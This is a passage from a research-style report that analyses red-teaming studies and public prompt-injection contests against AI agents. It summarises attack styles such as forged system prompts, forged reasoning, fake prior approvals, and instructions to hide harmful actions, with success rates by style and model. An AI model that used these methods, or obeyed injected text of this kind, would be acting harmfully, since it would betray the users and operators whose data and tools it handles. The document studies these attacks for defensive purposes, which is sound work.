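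Kaushik and colleagues next trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and tested them on two groups of datasets. One group was the three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI*. The other was 12 outside datasets, with questions on subjects such as biomedicine, news, trivia and school textbooks. The table averages the percentage of answers that were exactly right, for models trained on the questions collected with BERT:

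| Tested on | Model trained | Ordinary set | Random set | Successful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adversarial datasets | BERT | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| | ELECTRA | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| 12 outside datasets | BERT | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| | ELECTRA | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |

On the adversarial datasets, all three models did better after training on questions from people who had tried to fool BERT, with RoBERTa gaining nine points. Keeping only the questions that succeeded didn't increase the gain for any model, and it cancelled the gain for BERT and ELECTRA. On the outside datasets, every model did best after training on the ordinary questions. Training on all the questions written to fool BERT lowered scores by one to three points, and keeping only the successful ones lowered them by another five to seven, so selection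 accounts for 70 to 80% of the loss.

One exception was DROP, an outside dataset on which RoBERTa scored 24.4 after training on the ordinary set and 38.1 after training on the random set. But people had written DROP's questions to fool a model too, so it resembles the first group of tests. The loss was also much smaller with the questions collected against ELECTRA, about two points for BERT and RoBERTa and none for ELECTRA itself.

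Adding the new questions to the original training data, instead of using them alone, did not always prevent the damage. On the SearchQA dataset, BERT scored 11.3 with only the original data. Its score rose to 13.6 when the researchers added the ordinary set, barely changed with the random set (11.2) and fell to 8.7 with the successful set.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if people kept writing examples for years while the model kept learning. To make this feasible, they limited the task to ten passages from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever, a squirrel cage and Michael Faraday's childhood. Crowdworkers wrote some statements that followed from a passage and some that didn't.

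The researchers had three groups of writers work in parallel for 20 rounds, with 550 statements per group in each round. The first group saw no model. The second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool one that was retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. No one could join more than one group. Three other people then labelled each statement. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and it stayed in the dataset only if four of the five agreed.

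The statements show what writers had to do to fool the updated model. In the last round, a writer working without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage says almost outright. A writer facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts. This is true, because the passage mentions that his father was one of ten children, but the model got it wrong.

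For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same passages without a model in the loop, and dropped 21 that crowdworkers found unclear. Training on the ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy through the first four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off while the other two conditions kept improving. After 20 rounds, the best model trained on data from the updated condition reached 84.4%, against 93.2% for people. Wallace and colleagues report 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of roughly 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. The fixed condition finished in between, and all the differences were statistically significant.

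Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, which had played no part in the collection, on each dataset to check whether statements written to beat RoBERTa were useful only to RoBERTa. Its accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the data collected with the fixed model, and 85.8% with the data collected with the updated model. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the best data than with the ordinary data, so much of the benefit carried over, though not all of it.

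They also compared the datasets themselves, cutting them to the same size first:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs (bigrams) | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the statement alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
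| Share of the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the updated model led people to write more diverse statements with fewer artifacts. They are right about the direction, but the table makes the effect look bigger than it is. Statements written against the updated model were 20% longer than ordinary ones, and longer texts contain more different word pairs anyway, so a 10% increase in different word pairs is weak evidence of variety. The similarity row, which compares each statement with its nearest neighbour by counting shared runs of words, is more informative. Writers facing the fixed model repeated one another about as much as ordinary writers did, and only those facing the updated model repeated one another less.

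The artifact figures should also be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The hypothesis-only test beat that baseline by 17 points in the ordinary data, 13 in the data written against the fixed model, and 15 in the data written against the updated model. Writing to fool a model weakened the artifacts somewhat, but updating the model did not weaken them further.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

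Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions usually made models worse on outside tests. Wallace and colleagues found that training on adversarial statements made models better, but they tested on the same passages the training data came from. On two outside datasets, including one designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, all three versions of their model scored about the same as the model they had started with.

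The number of rounds also matters. Ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of the longer study, consistent with the single-round result. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 statements per passage. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, and that such examples help only when there are many of them.

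Only one of the two studies updated the target model between rounds, but this can't be the main reason their results differ, because data written to fool a fixed model also beat ordinary data after 20 rounds. In the ALBERT test, using a fixed model as the target added 1.5 points, and updating it added another 1.2.

Another difference may matter more, which is that Wallace and colleagues kept every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their datasets therefore correspond to the random sets in the earlier study, which did much less harm than the successful sets.

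### Does adversarial collection reward odd cases?

Selection also draws a well-known objection from Bowman and Dahl (2021). In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, they argue that collecting whatever a current model gets wrong makes a test hard without ensuring that it is good. A reading test should cover the full range of skills that reading requires. If a model already handles dates well, questions about dates disappear from the test, although reading still requires understanding dates. The dataset becomes concentrated on that model's particular weaknesses and loses variety. This method also creates a bad incentive, because a new model can reach the top of the ranking by making different mistakes, such as failing on dates, without making fewer.

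The question types closely fit this argument. "When" questions made up 13% of the ordinary set but only 4% of the questions that fooled the model, and models trained on the questions that fooled it did worse on almost every other test. Some writers also produced the kind of odd question that Bowman and Dahl had in mind. One asked for the number one less than the largest number in the passage, although the instructions ruled out questions about a passage's structure.

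The 20-round study fits less well, because its adversarial statements were at least as varied as the ordinary ones and prepared models better for a broad test that experts had written without a model. Bowman and Dahl are therefore right about datasets that keep only successes, but there is much weaker evidence that asking people to fool a model narrows what they write. This is a reason for red teams to keep failed attacks. An archive of only successes leaves out the attacks the agent resisted, so it can't be used to check whether later versions still resist them.

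*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for adversarial collection, argues in favor of the method. It acknowledges that adversarial collection costs more, and that the cost will probably rise as models get harder to fool, but expects the resulting tests to stay useful for longer. It is less sure about the value of the data for training. It recommends collecting against the best available models, preferably several with different strengths.

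Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much repeated rounds can reduce a model's error rate in principle. Suppose training always produces a model with an error rate of at most ε on its training data. In each round, people find a fair sample of the current model's errors, and the researchers mix it with the earlier data and train again. If the first dataset resembles the cases of interest, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate on the order of ε². If ε is 10%, that is on the order of 1%.

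More rounds do not necessarily help. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however long the process runs. This happens because a new model can stay within its allowed error on the mixture and still fail on examples that earlier models had learned. In simulations with SNLI and a set of images, the error also levelled off above zero. The proof does not show that every real project must stall after three rounds. Wallace and colleagues' project improved for much longer, although they stopped after 20 rounds because progress was fading.

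The same theory supports the worry about odd cases. If some examples have no reliable label, no model can learn them, so they keep counting as successes and eventually make up a substantial part of the dataset. Strict label checks, like those in the 20-round study, are the natural way to prevent this. In red teaming, the equivalent is a clear rule for what counts as a successful attack.

### Updating the target when a model writes the attacks

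*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared training a language model to attack a fixed target with training it to attack a target that also learned. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 forbidden requests, and its training rewarded every attack that worked. Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks for the same request, as a percentage of the distance before training. After 12 iterations, the distance was 50% with the fixed target and 89% with the target that learned. After 24 iterations, the figures were 52% and 55%.

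Updating the target therefore delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Chance may explain part of the gap at iteration 12, because there was only one run of each kind and the two had already diverged before the target's first update. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which was more than five times the typical variation between three earlier runs at that stage. Each update was small, and a target that learned faster might have kept the attacks varied for longer.

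In those three earlier runs, the successful attacks lay closer together than the full set of attacks after each of 72 training updates. The successful human-written questions were also less varied than the full set of attempts. The attacker then trained on its successes, which people do less mechanically, so human-written attacks may not narrow at the same speed.

Two other projects report similar results. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that attackers trained against a fixed model collapsed into tight clusters, while those trained alongside a model that kept changing stayed more spread out. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attackers trained alone improved mainly against the model they had practised on and did worse against others.

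### Tests that penalise the model used to build them

Adversarial test sets tend to be hardest for the model that people wrote them against. Few such datasets exist, so *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* relies mostly on a substitute that takes less work. It uses a model to filter the easy examples out of existing tests. Simple classifiers predict each example's label from the model's embeddings, and the procedure removes the examples that most classifiers get right. It repeats these steps until a round removes few examples. The study did this with 18 models on four datasets.

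Filtering made the test much harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the part that remained after filtering with the strongest model. Filtering also changed the ranking. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, nearly every model dropped several places on the test it was used to filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was used for filtering. Some of that change is noise, since scores are close together when a test is hard for every model.

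Stronger filters also left more examples that human labellers had disagreed on. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a ranking based on them can depend on the most disputed labels.

Among the human-written datasets, the penalty appears in the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the model the writers were trying to fool, did clearly worse. The study describes this result as tentative because it could check only two models used this way. The same problem would affect a comparison of two agents on attacks that people had developed against only one of them.

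### How far the results apply to agents

All the human experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. The largest of the 18 models in the filtering study had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tasks were also easy to describe, such as choosing a label or picking out a phrase, and a writer could see at once whether the model's answer was wrong. An attacker who wants an agent to send money or leak a file may have to get through several steps and may have many more approaches to try.

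The measures are also a poor match for this question. Opening words, word pairs and sentence length describe wording, and neither experiment grouped its examples by anything like attack style.

The incentives differ too. Crowdworkers earned 15 cents for fooling a model and had five or ten tries per passage, so they had little reason to spend an hour developing an unusual idea. They also worked alone, while participants in a public contest can copy one another's successful attacks.

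## What the logs of public attack contests show

Public contests are closer to real attacks on agents than these experiments were. Participants can spend weeks on the same agents, compete for large prizes and choose what to try. Organisers often log failed attempts too, so researchers can study what people tried as well as what worked.

The early contests did not involve agents. In HackAPrompt, from 2023, participants tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to talk a model into revealing a secret. A capture-the-flag contest in 2024 let people defend a secret as well as attack one. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes these as forerunners of its own contest, which targeted an email assistant. The models in the early contests had no email or files to act on, so an attacker had little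 reason to disguise a harmful command as routine maintenance.

A later benchmark based on Gandalf, called b3, contains 30 test situations and draws on 194,331 attacks from the public. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives indirect evidence of how varied those situations are by measuring how consistently three recent models rank from weakest to strongest across them. It uses Kendall's W, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order in every situation and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W was 0.71 for b3 and 0.19 for the paper's own scenarios. The high figure is weak evidence that b3's attacks share a style. The attacks may keep exploiting the same weakness, but W would also be high if one model were weaker against attacks of every kind.

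### One email task and 208,095 texts

In LLMail-Inject, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each attack was a single email. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarize recent mail or answer a question about it. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, no defence flagged it, and the assistant then sent a message the attacker had specified. The first phase had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four task versions, two models and five defences, and the second phase had 24.

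Participants made 461,640 attempts, counting each email sent to each challenge, but only 208,095 distinct texts. Much of the repetition probably comes from teams trying an email developed for one challenge on others.

Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the variety of these texts by grouping them into 500 clusters with k-means. They represented each text by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The 20 largest clusters each contained between 1,000 and 3,000 texts, or about 0.5% to 1.4% of the collection. They conclude that even the most common attack strategies account for only a small fraction of the collection.

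That conclusion doesn't follow, because clusters based on words group attacks by wording and topic. A forged system notice in Spanish shares almost no words with the same notice in English, so the two would land in different clusters even though the style is the same. The researchers also set the number of clusters at 500, so the average cluster would hold about 416 texts whatever people wrote.

A second clustering program, HDBSCAN, is more informative about wording because it looks for dense groups and leaves out any text that doesn't belong to one. It found 198 groups and left out 92,615 texts, or 45% of the collection, so people clearly did not just copy a few templates. But the other 55% fell into groups averaging nearly 600 texts, so many texts were also worded similarly.

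Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model read the successful attacks from the second phase in batches of ten and update a list of techniques after each batch. By the model's division, these attacks used at least 12 families of techniques, including posing as an authority, imitating the format of a tool call, social pressure and forged summaries. The list doesn't show whether one family accounts for most of the attacks, and it leaves out the first phase, which produced more successes.

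As in the question-writing studies, people adapted to what the model they were attacking got wrong. Direct instructions worked on Phi-3, the weaker of the two models in the first phase, but attackers had to mislead GPT-4o-mini with text that seemed to fit the user's request. The top teams often forged the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. They also disguised characters and wrote in several languages.

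In the second phase, the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to vary their wording. They could still use the same method. For example, someone whose forged system notice was blocked could write a different forged notice.

The first phase also shows how much a defence can change which attacks succeed. The assistant sent exactly the message the attacker wanted about 24,400 times, but the defences flagged about 21,400 of those emails, or 88%. Only about 3,000 attempts, less than 1% of the total, both worked and went unflagged. The assistant was also less likely to use its sending tool in response to emails that got past the defences (4%) than in response to flagged ones (19%). An archive of complete successes would therefore leave out most of the attacks that worked on the model, and would probably underrepresent blunt commands.

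### Common methods in 1.8 million attempts

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025 was much broader. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran it with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios fell into four categories: leaking private information, adopting a forbidden goal, producing forbidden content and taking a forbidden action. In one scenario, participants had to get a medical clerk's AI assistant to reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to hide text in an event listing that would make a scheduling assistant delete the user's calendar.

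More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the contest, gives a higher average of 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can include several attempts. By that measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

The paper describes three common styles. In the first, the attacker imitates the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's operator gives it. Some attackers replaced all the instructions, while others added an exception to a single rule. In the second, the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model seems to have already considered and approved the request. In the third, the attacker forges a notice that a new session has begun or that the user's details have changed, which makes the forbidden action look allowed.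 For example, an agent that must not sell a product to a child might receive a notice that the customer is now an adult.

All three styles forge text that seems to come from somewhere other than the attacker, so they would probably share one label in a short list. Variants of just one style, the forged system prompt, worked on every model and in every scenario. If one method is enough to break every agent, an attacker can do well without looking for another, so we can learn little from the total number of successes about how many other methods would have worked.

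### How far attacks were tailored to one target

Zou and colleagues also write that most attacks were "highly tailored" to a particular scenario and model, although a significant subset worked across many with small changes. To find this subset, they linked each successful single-message attack to those of its 100 nearest neighbours that targeted other scenarios and had a similarity above 0.9. The clusters they display cover at least five scenarios and two models.

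One attack template from the contest worked in many scenarios. It has a blank where the attacker can insert any forbidden request. The template got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50% and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

The clustering method can miss templates like this, and it is most likely to miss the most heavily copied ones. Suppose a participant sends 300 slightly different copies of one template against the medical assistant and 300 against the calendar assistant. The 100 nearest neighbours of each copy may all come from the same scenario, because those texts share a target as well as a template. The program then doesn't link the two scenarios, and the template looks tailored to each of them.

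More importantly, a threshold this high only detects attacks with nearly the same wording, and attacks with tailored wording can still share a style. When Zou and colleagues mapped the successful attacks from a single scenario, in which the agent had to buy an item, they found groups that roughly matched broader strategies. Differences in method were easier to see when the target stayed the same.

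Some of the successes exploited the scoring. One task was to make an agent answer in French, which its rules did not allow. A participant passed the automatic judge by asking the agent to repeat one hundred times a French word that is nearly the same in English. Another task required the agent to knowingly sell insulin at an illegal price, but a participant convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated and the price was fair. Zou and colleagues treat both as false successes. They found them by reading a portion of the submissions, so the total is unknown. Any count of successful styles will therefore include some that work only on the contest's judges.

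### A closer count of styles

The best data on styles come from a later Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

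Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. The attackers saw the whole conversation before writing and knew which action they had to cause, so these rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve.

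Dziemian and colleagues built their list of 27 styles from the submissions alone. A model then applied the labels to all attempts, most of which nobody had submitted. A style that people tried only in attempts they abandoned may therefore have no label. Some of the counts were:

| Style | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Argue that the action is justified | 51% | 3.5% |
| Tell the agent to hide the action | 44% | 3.0% |
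| Pose as an authority or as the user | 41% | 3.4% |
| Place the instruction in ordinary-looking content | 38% | 3.4% |
| Forge a system prompt | 30% | 3.6% |
| Redefine words to make the action sound harmless | 13% | 1.9% |
| Forge the agent's reasoning | 5% | 4.3% |
| Promise rewards or threaten punishment | 2% | 4.0% |
| Repeat the instruction many times | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Use or mix in another language | 0.6% | 1.9% |
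| Appeal to emotions | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The shares add up to much more than 100% because the average attempt has four labels. The 27 styles have about 1.09 million labels in total, and the five most common styles account for 51% of them. The entropy formula gives an effective number of about 17.6 styles and an evenness of 0.87. Both figures would be far lower if nearly everyone used the same two or three methods.

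The effective number of styles still depends on how the list divides them. Six of the 27 labels are for forged text: system prompts, conversation turns, tool outputs, error messages, reasoning, and the symbols that separate parts of a text. These six account for about 24% of the labels assigned, and treating them as one style would lower the effective number to about 12. Some common labels, such as arguing that the action is justified, describe elements that can be combined with almost any method.

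The second most common style was telling the agent to hide what it did, which participants did in 44% of attempts, partly because the rules required concealment in nearly every scenario. A contest without that requirement would probably have far fewer such attacks, even with the same participants and agents.

### Did people choose the styles that worked?

Success rates differed little between styles, ranging from 1.6% to 4.3%, with 24 of the 27 styles between 3.0% and 4.3%. The successful attacks must therefore have contained roughly the same mix of styles as all attempts, unlike the questions written against BERT, where selection removed most of the "when" questions. The rates are similar partly because each attempt counts towards about four styles, which brings the styles' rates closer to the average.

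People also didn't concentrate on the most successful styles. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, but appeared in only 5% of attempts. Redefining words worked less than half as often, yet people used it more than twice as much. A few persistent participants could have caused this, since Dziemian and colleagues did not correct for people who sent many attempts in a single style. Participants may also have redefined words mainly in difficult scenarios.

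A style's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. Repeating an instruction many times appeared in fewer than 1% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded at the same rate as attempts with the most popular style. About 80 of the 2,297 attempts with repetition succeeded. Rewards and threats appeared in about one attempt in forty and had the third-highest success rate. If the contest had been a hundredth of its size, the organisers would have seen about 23 attempts with repetition and probably one success or none, and they might have concluded that the agents resisted it.

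The most successful styles also differed between types of agent. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the styles separately for tool-using, coding and computer-operating agents and compared the top three in each ranking. Only one style, attaching a harmful shell command to harmless ones, appeared in more than one top three. Drawing three lists of three at random from 27 styles would produce about one repeat on average, so the rankings look unrelated. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attackers have different goals with different kinds of agent, which would fit this result. The success rates are so close together, though, that the order at the top could also be largely noise.

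The results are more consistent when grouped by model family. Forged reasoning was among the three most successful styles against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude models and open-weight models. The OpenAI and Claude models were also especially vulnerable to forged separators, while the open-weight models had other weak points. A red team that tests only one model may therefore find the shared weaknesses but miss those specific to other models.

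### Five templates, four of them by one person each

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for successful attacks that stayed nearly the same across scenarios. They linked attacks whose similarity exceeded 0.8 and kept only groups that covered at least three scenarios. Five groups remained:

| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated world with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
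| A formal document that claims to replace the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| A decorated list of supposedly high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented "alignment" modes that change how rules apply | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A harmless opening, such as a job application, then commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

These groups contain 117 attacks, or 1.4% of the 8,648 successes. The paper is unclear about whether the search covered all the successes or only the 2,679 that the researchers selected for a benchmark, in which case the share would be 4.4%. By this measure, most successful attacks did not come from a few universal templates.

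The filter leaves out a lot of repetition, however. A template that one participant sent 500 times in two scenarios would not appear in the table, because a group had to cover three. If the researchers searched only the benchmark, its limit of nine attacks per model and scenario would shrink the groups further. Long passages about the scenario can also push two copies of a template below the threshold. The figure of 117 attacks therefore covers only broadly reusable templates. Measuring how much participants copied themselves or one another would also require clustering the attacks within each scenario.

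Four of the five groups each contain attacks by only one person, so the similarity within them reflects individual habits. Only the last group, with 19 attacks by nine participants, suggests that different people arrived at the same text. They may have known the same technique, but the group covers only three scenarios, so the similar openings may also come from the scenarios. For example, several people attacking an agent that reads job applications would naturally begin with a job application.

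The largest group best shows what a contest might miss. Its author told the agent it was in a simulation, a style that appeared in only 3.4% of all attempts, and succeeded in about half of the scenarios. Without this participant, the log would have 63 fewer successes. The organisers would still have seen some sign of the weakness, because other participants used the same style, but they might not have learned that one template could work so widely.

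One person can have so much influence because participation was very uneven. The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and about 150 successes each. The other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. A contest with hundreds of entrants may therefore have only a few dozen who explore the agents in any depth.

### Attacks by competing programs

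In the AgentBeats Security Arena, held in March and April 2026, teams entered programs that attacked and defended without human help. All of them ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The attacking program had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier answers, while the defender had no record of earlier rounds. An attack succeeded if the harmful result appeared in a specific part of the defender's output, such as a changed verdict or an inflated order quantity.

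The cloud company Lambda, which ran the contest with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, clustered 1,433 winning attacks. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, 664 of them, or 46%, fell into four "rhetorical shapes". Together, these four worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios, while the other six clusters were each concentrated in a single scenario. In one of the four, fake prior approval, the attacker invents a memo or an approval code and asks the agent to skip the usual checks. This got one agent to accept an expense claim and another to accept a hugely inflated order.

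Lambda argues from these results that developers should test attack methods as well as subject areas. The four broad clusters support this, because a developer who had tested only the expense agent could have missed the same weakness in the ordering agent. The six narrow clusters are harder to interpret. They may be methods that work against only one kind of agent, or the clustering may have grouped the attacks by subject because all attacks in a scenario mention the same things.

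The concentration figure also depends on which attacks are counted. Jain and colleagues, who wrote both accounts of the contest, count 3,439 wins in 17,584 battles in their paper, excluding battles in which the defending program broke down. Their strictest scoring leaves 2,328 wins. Lambda's 1,433 "clean" attacks, from nearly the same number of battles, are therefore only 42% to 62% of those wins. The true concentration could be higher than 46% if the missing attacks were mostly duplicates, or lower if they came from unusual strategies that were hard to judge.

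The attacks also came from few independent authors. Lambda refers to 22 teams, while the paper lists 21 teams that submitted attackers, plus a baseline program from the organisers. A program may produce hundreds of winning attacks from one person's instructions, and gpt-oss-20b may add patterns of its own. The 46% therefore doesn't measure how often people independently choose the same methods.

Two teams moved at least 13 places between the public scenarios, which they could practise on, and the final ones, which they hadn't seen. The team that fell had built a separate kind of attack for each type of scenario. The team that rose had written a general set of methods, and its program chose among them based on the defender's answers. Here, general methods were a good way to prepare for unfamiliar agents. Clustering by style can therefore be a sensible choice by an attacker and does not necessarily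 show a lack of imagination.

A single failed attack is weak evidence about a style as a whole. In the logs, about 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical counterpart that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. In one ten-round battle over whether to accept a research paper, a bare command to override the rules had no effect. The same kind of command worked later, when the attacker attributed it to a committee and gave a plausible error as the reason. A developer who had seen only the first command fail could have marked that style as tested.

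At the other extreme, 222 winning attacks (15%) were shorter than about 100 characters. Many were ordinary-sounding questions with a plausible pretext, and they succeeded in 17 of the 21 scenarios. Short questions have few features for text-based clustering to use in identifying a method, which is another reason to treat the boundaries between the ten clusters with caution.

### How many styles are missing from the logs?

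Across the contests, attacks vary much more in wording than in method. People wrote more than 200,000 different emails for LLMail-Inject, and a model sorted the successful ones it read into 12 families. In the indirect injection contest, 271,588 attempts reduced to 27 styles. Part of this contrast is inevitable, since any useful list of styles has far fewer entries than there are texts. But the same methods, especially forged instructions and false authority, recur in contests with different organisers, agents and goals, and the choice of labels alone can't easily explain that.

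The Good-Turing method can't reliably estimate from these logs the chance that the next attack will use a new style. In the indirect injection contest, the estimate is zero because no style appeared exactly once; the rarest of the 27 appeared 1,152 times. This doesn't show that the search was complete, because the researchers reduced nearly 1,000 clusters to 27 and would have merged any method that only one person had tried into a broader style or dropped it.

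LLMail-Inject can give the opposite answer, an estimate of about 45%, if each of the 92,615 ungrouped texts counts as its own style. That figure is just as unreliable as the estimate of zero, because a text with unusual wording may still use a common method. The gap between the two estimates comes mainly from how the researchers sorted the texts. A better estimate would need a list of styles that keeps the rare ones, and it would count each participant as one sample.

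In the indirect injection contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no general slowdown, so participants had not run out of working attacks. This doesn't show whether their attacks were varied, because they could have kept up the same rate by reusing one method. Dziemian and colleagues link sharp rises for two models to the discovery of templates that worked widely.

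The contest rules excluded some attacks. In the indirect injection contest, the attacker controlled a single passage in one document or message and had one chance to influence the agent, so nobody could build up trust over several exchanges or split an instruction between two documents. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra filters, so participants had no reason to develop ways to evade them. LLMail-Inject had filters, but every attack had the same basic goal of making the assistant send an email. A style may be missing from either log only because the contest gave people no way or no reason to use it.

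Outsiders can check few of these counts. Abdelnabi and colleagues released their whole dataset, but the full data from the two Gray Swan contests are not public. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks against one model and gave the complete set to the British and American government institutes. Withholding working attacks is reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from testing whether a different list of styles would change the result.

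Repeated contests could provide better evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its model Beam, lists a first round of the indirect injection contest in late 2025 and five more by August 2026. If the organisers classified the attacks from all six rounds using one detailed list of styles, they could see whether new styles kept appearing and whether new participants introduced them. They could then try any style that first appeared in a later round on the agents from earlier rounds, to see whether earlier participants had missed a style that would have worked.

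## Why human attackers end up using the same methods

Attackers may keep returning to forged instructions and false authority because contests reward reuse, because they learned from the same examples, or because similar people enter every contest. An organiser could change any of these and might get more varied attacks. But the agents may also share one serious weakness that these methods exploit. In that case, the repetition reflects a real problem that developers need to fix.

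### What the prizes reward

About 91% of the $171,800 prize pool in the 2025 agent contest rewarded the number of successful attacks or their speed. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, $86,000 went to the participants who succeeded against the most pairs of model and task, with speed deciding ties. The organisers divided another $45,000 among all successes, or $5 each in the rules' example. They awarded the other $25,800 for being first to complete a whole round of tasks against a given model.

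Each pair counted only once per person, so nobody gained by sending many versions of an attack to the same target. The most profitable method was one that worked on many targets with small changes. A reused method earned as much as a new one, although *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the prizes as encouraging diverse strategies. The rules required variety only in a $10,000 side competition for finding harmless requests that agents refused, where each person's entries had to be "meaningfully distinct".

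Gray Swan reports that the top five participants each had 924 successes, so their ranking depended on who got there first. The contest had 44 tasks, and 924 is 21 times 44, so they had probably beaten every pair of model and task that counted. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft quotes one of the five, Wyatt Walls, as calling the contest "a race" and admitting that his prompts were not best practice but were good enough.

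A simple example shows why a paid attacker would stay with a familiar style. Suppose she has ten hours left and earns $5 per success. Her usual style lets her try four targets an hour and works on half of them, so she would get 20 successes and earn $100. She could instead spend eight hours looking for a new style, with a one in four chance of finding one that works on 90% of targets. If she found it, she would earn about $36 in her last two hours. If she didn't, she would go back to her usual style and earn $20. Searching would therefore earn her $24 on average.

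A bonus for new styles would have to exceed $304 to make the search worthwhile. Without a bonus, searching pays only when the usual style has almost stopped working, succeeding on about 5% of targets with these numbers.

Another of the five leaders, who competed as Clovis Mint, behaved similarly. He told Croft that on one task his general approach worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. He spent several hours rewording it before he switched to an invented conversation, which worked within ten minutes. This style is not rare. Dziemian and colleagues found forged conversation turns in 21% of the attempts in their later contest.

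Teams in LLMail-Inject, the email contest, seem to have had the same habit. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that teams often worked on one challenge until something succeeded, then reused that strategy on others. Teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 157 attempts with the simplest version of the email task, but 46 to 55 with each of the other three. Reuse could explain this pattern, though the number of attempts varied enormously between teams, and the simplest version was also unexpectedly hard with one of the two models.

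### Prizes for something other than the count

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a contest that instead rewarded short prompts. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, and a rival could take the prize with a shorter one. For the overall ranking, a success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (the word pieces that models read) in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues say penalising length encourages innovation.

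The $200 prize for brevity may encourage new methods, because it rules out some popular ones. For example, one of Clovis Mint's successful attacks in the other contest was a forged system prompt of 4,225 words, which is far too long to win. But a participant can shorten a prompt by deleting words and keeping the method. The ranking gave even less reason to innovate. Cutting a prompt from 200 tokens to 100 raised its score from 4,800 to 4,900, while a success on another challenge was worth nearly 5,000. If the ranking added up scores across challenges, it mainly rewarded the number of challenges solved, as the 2025 contest did.

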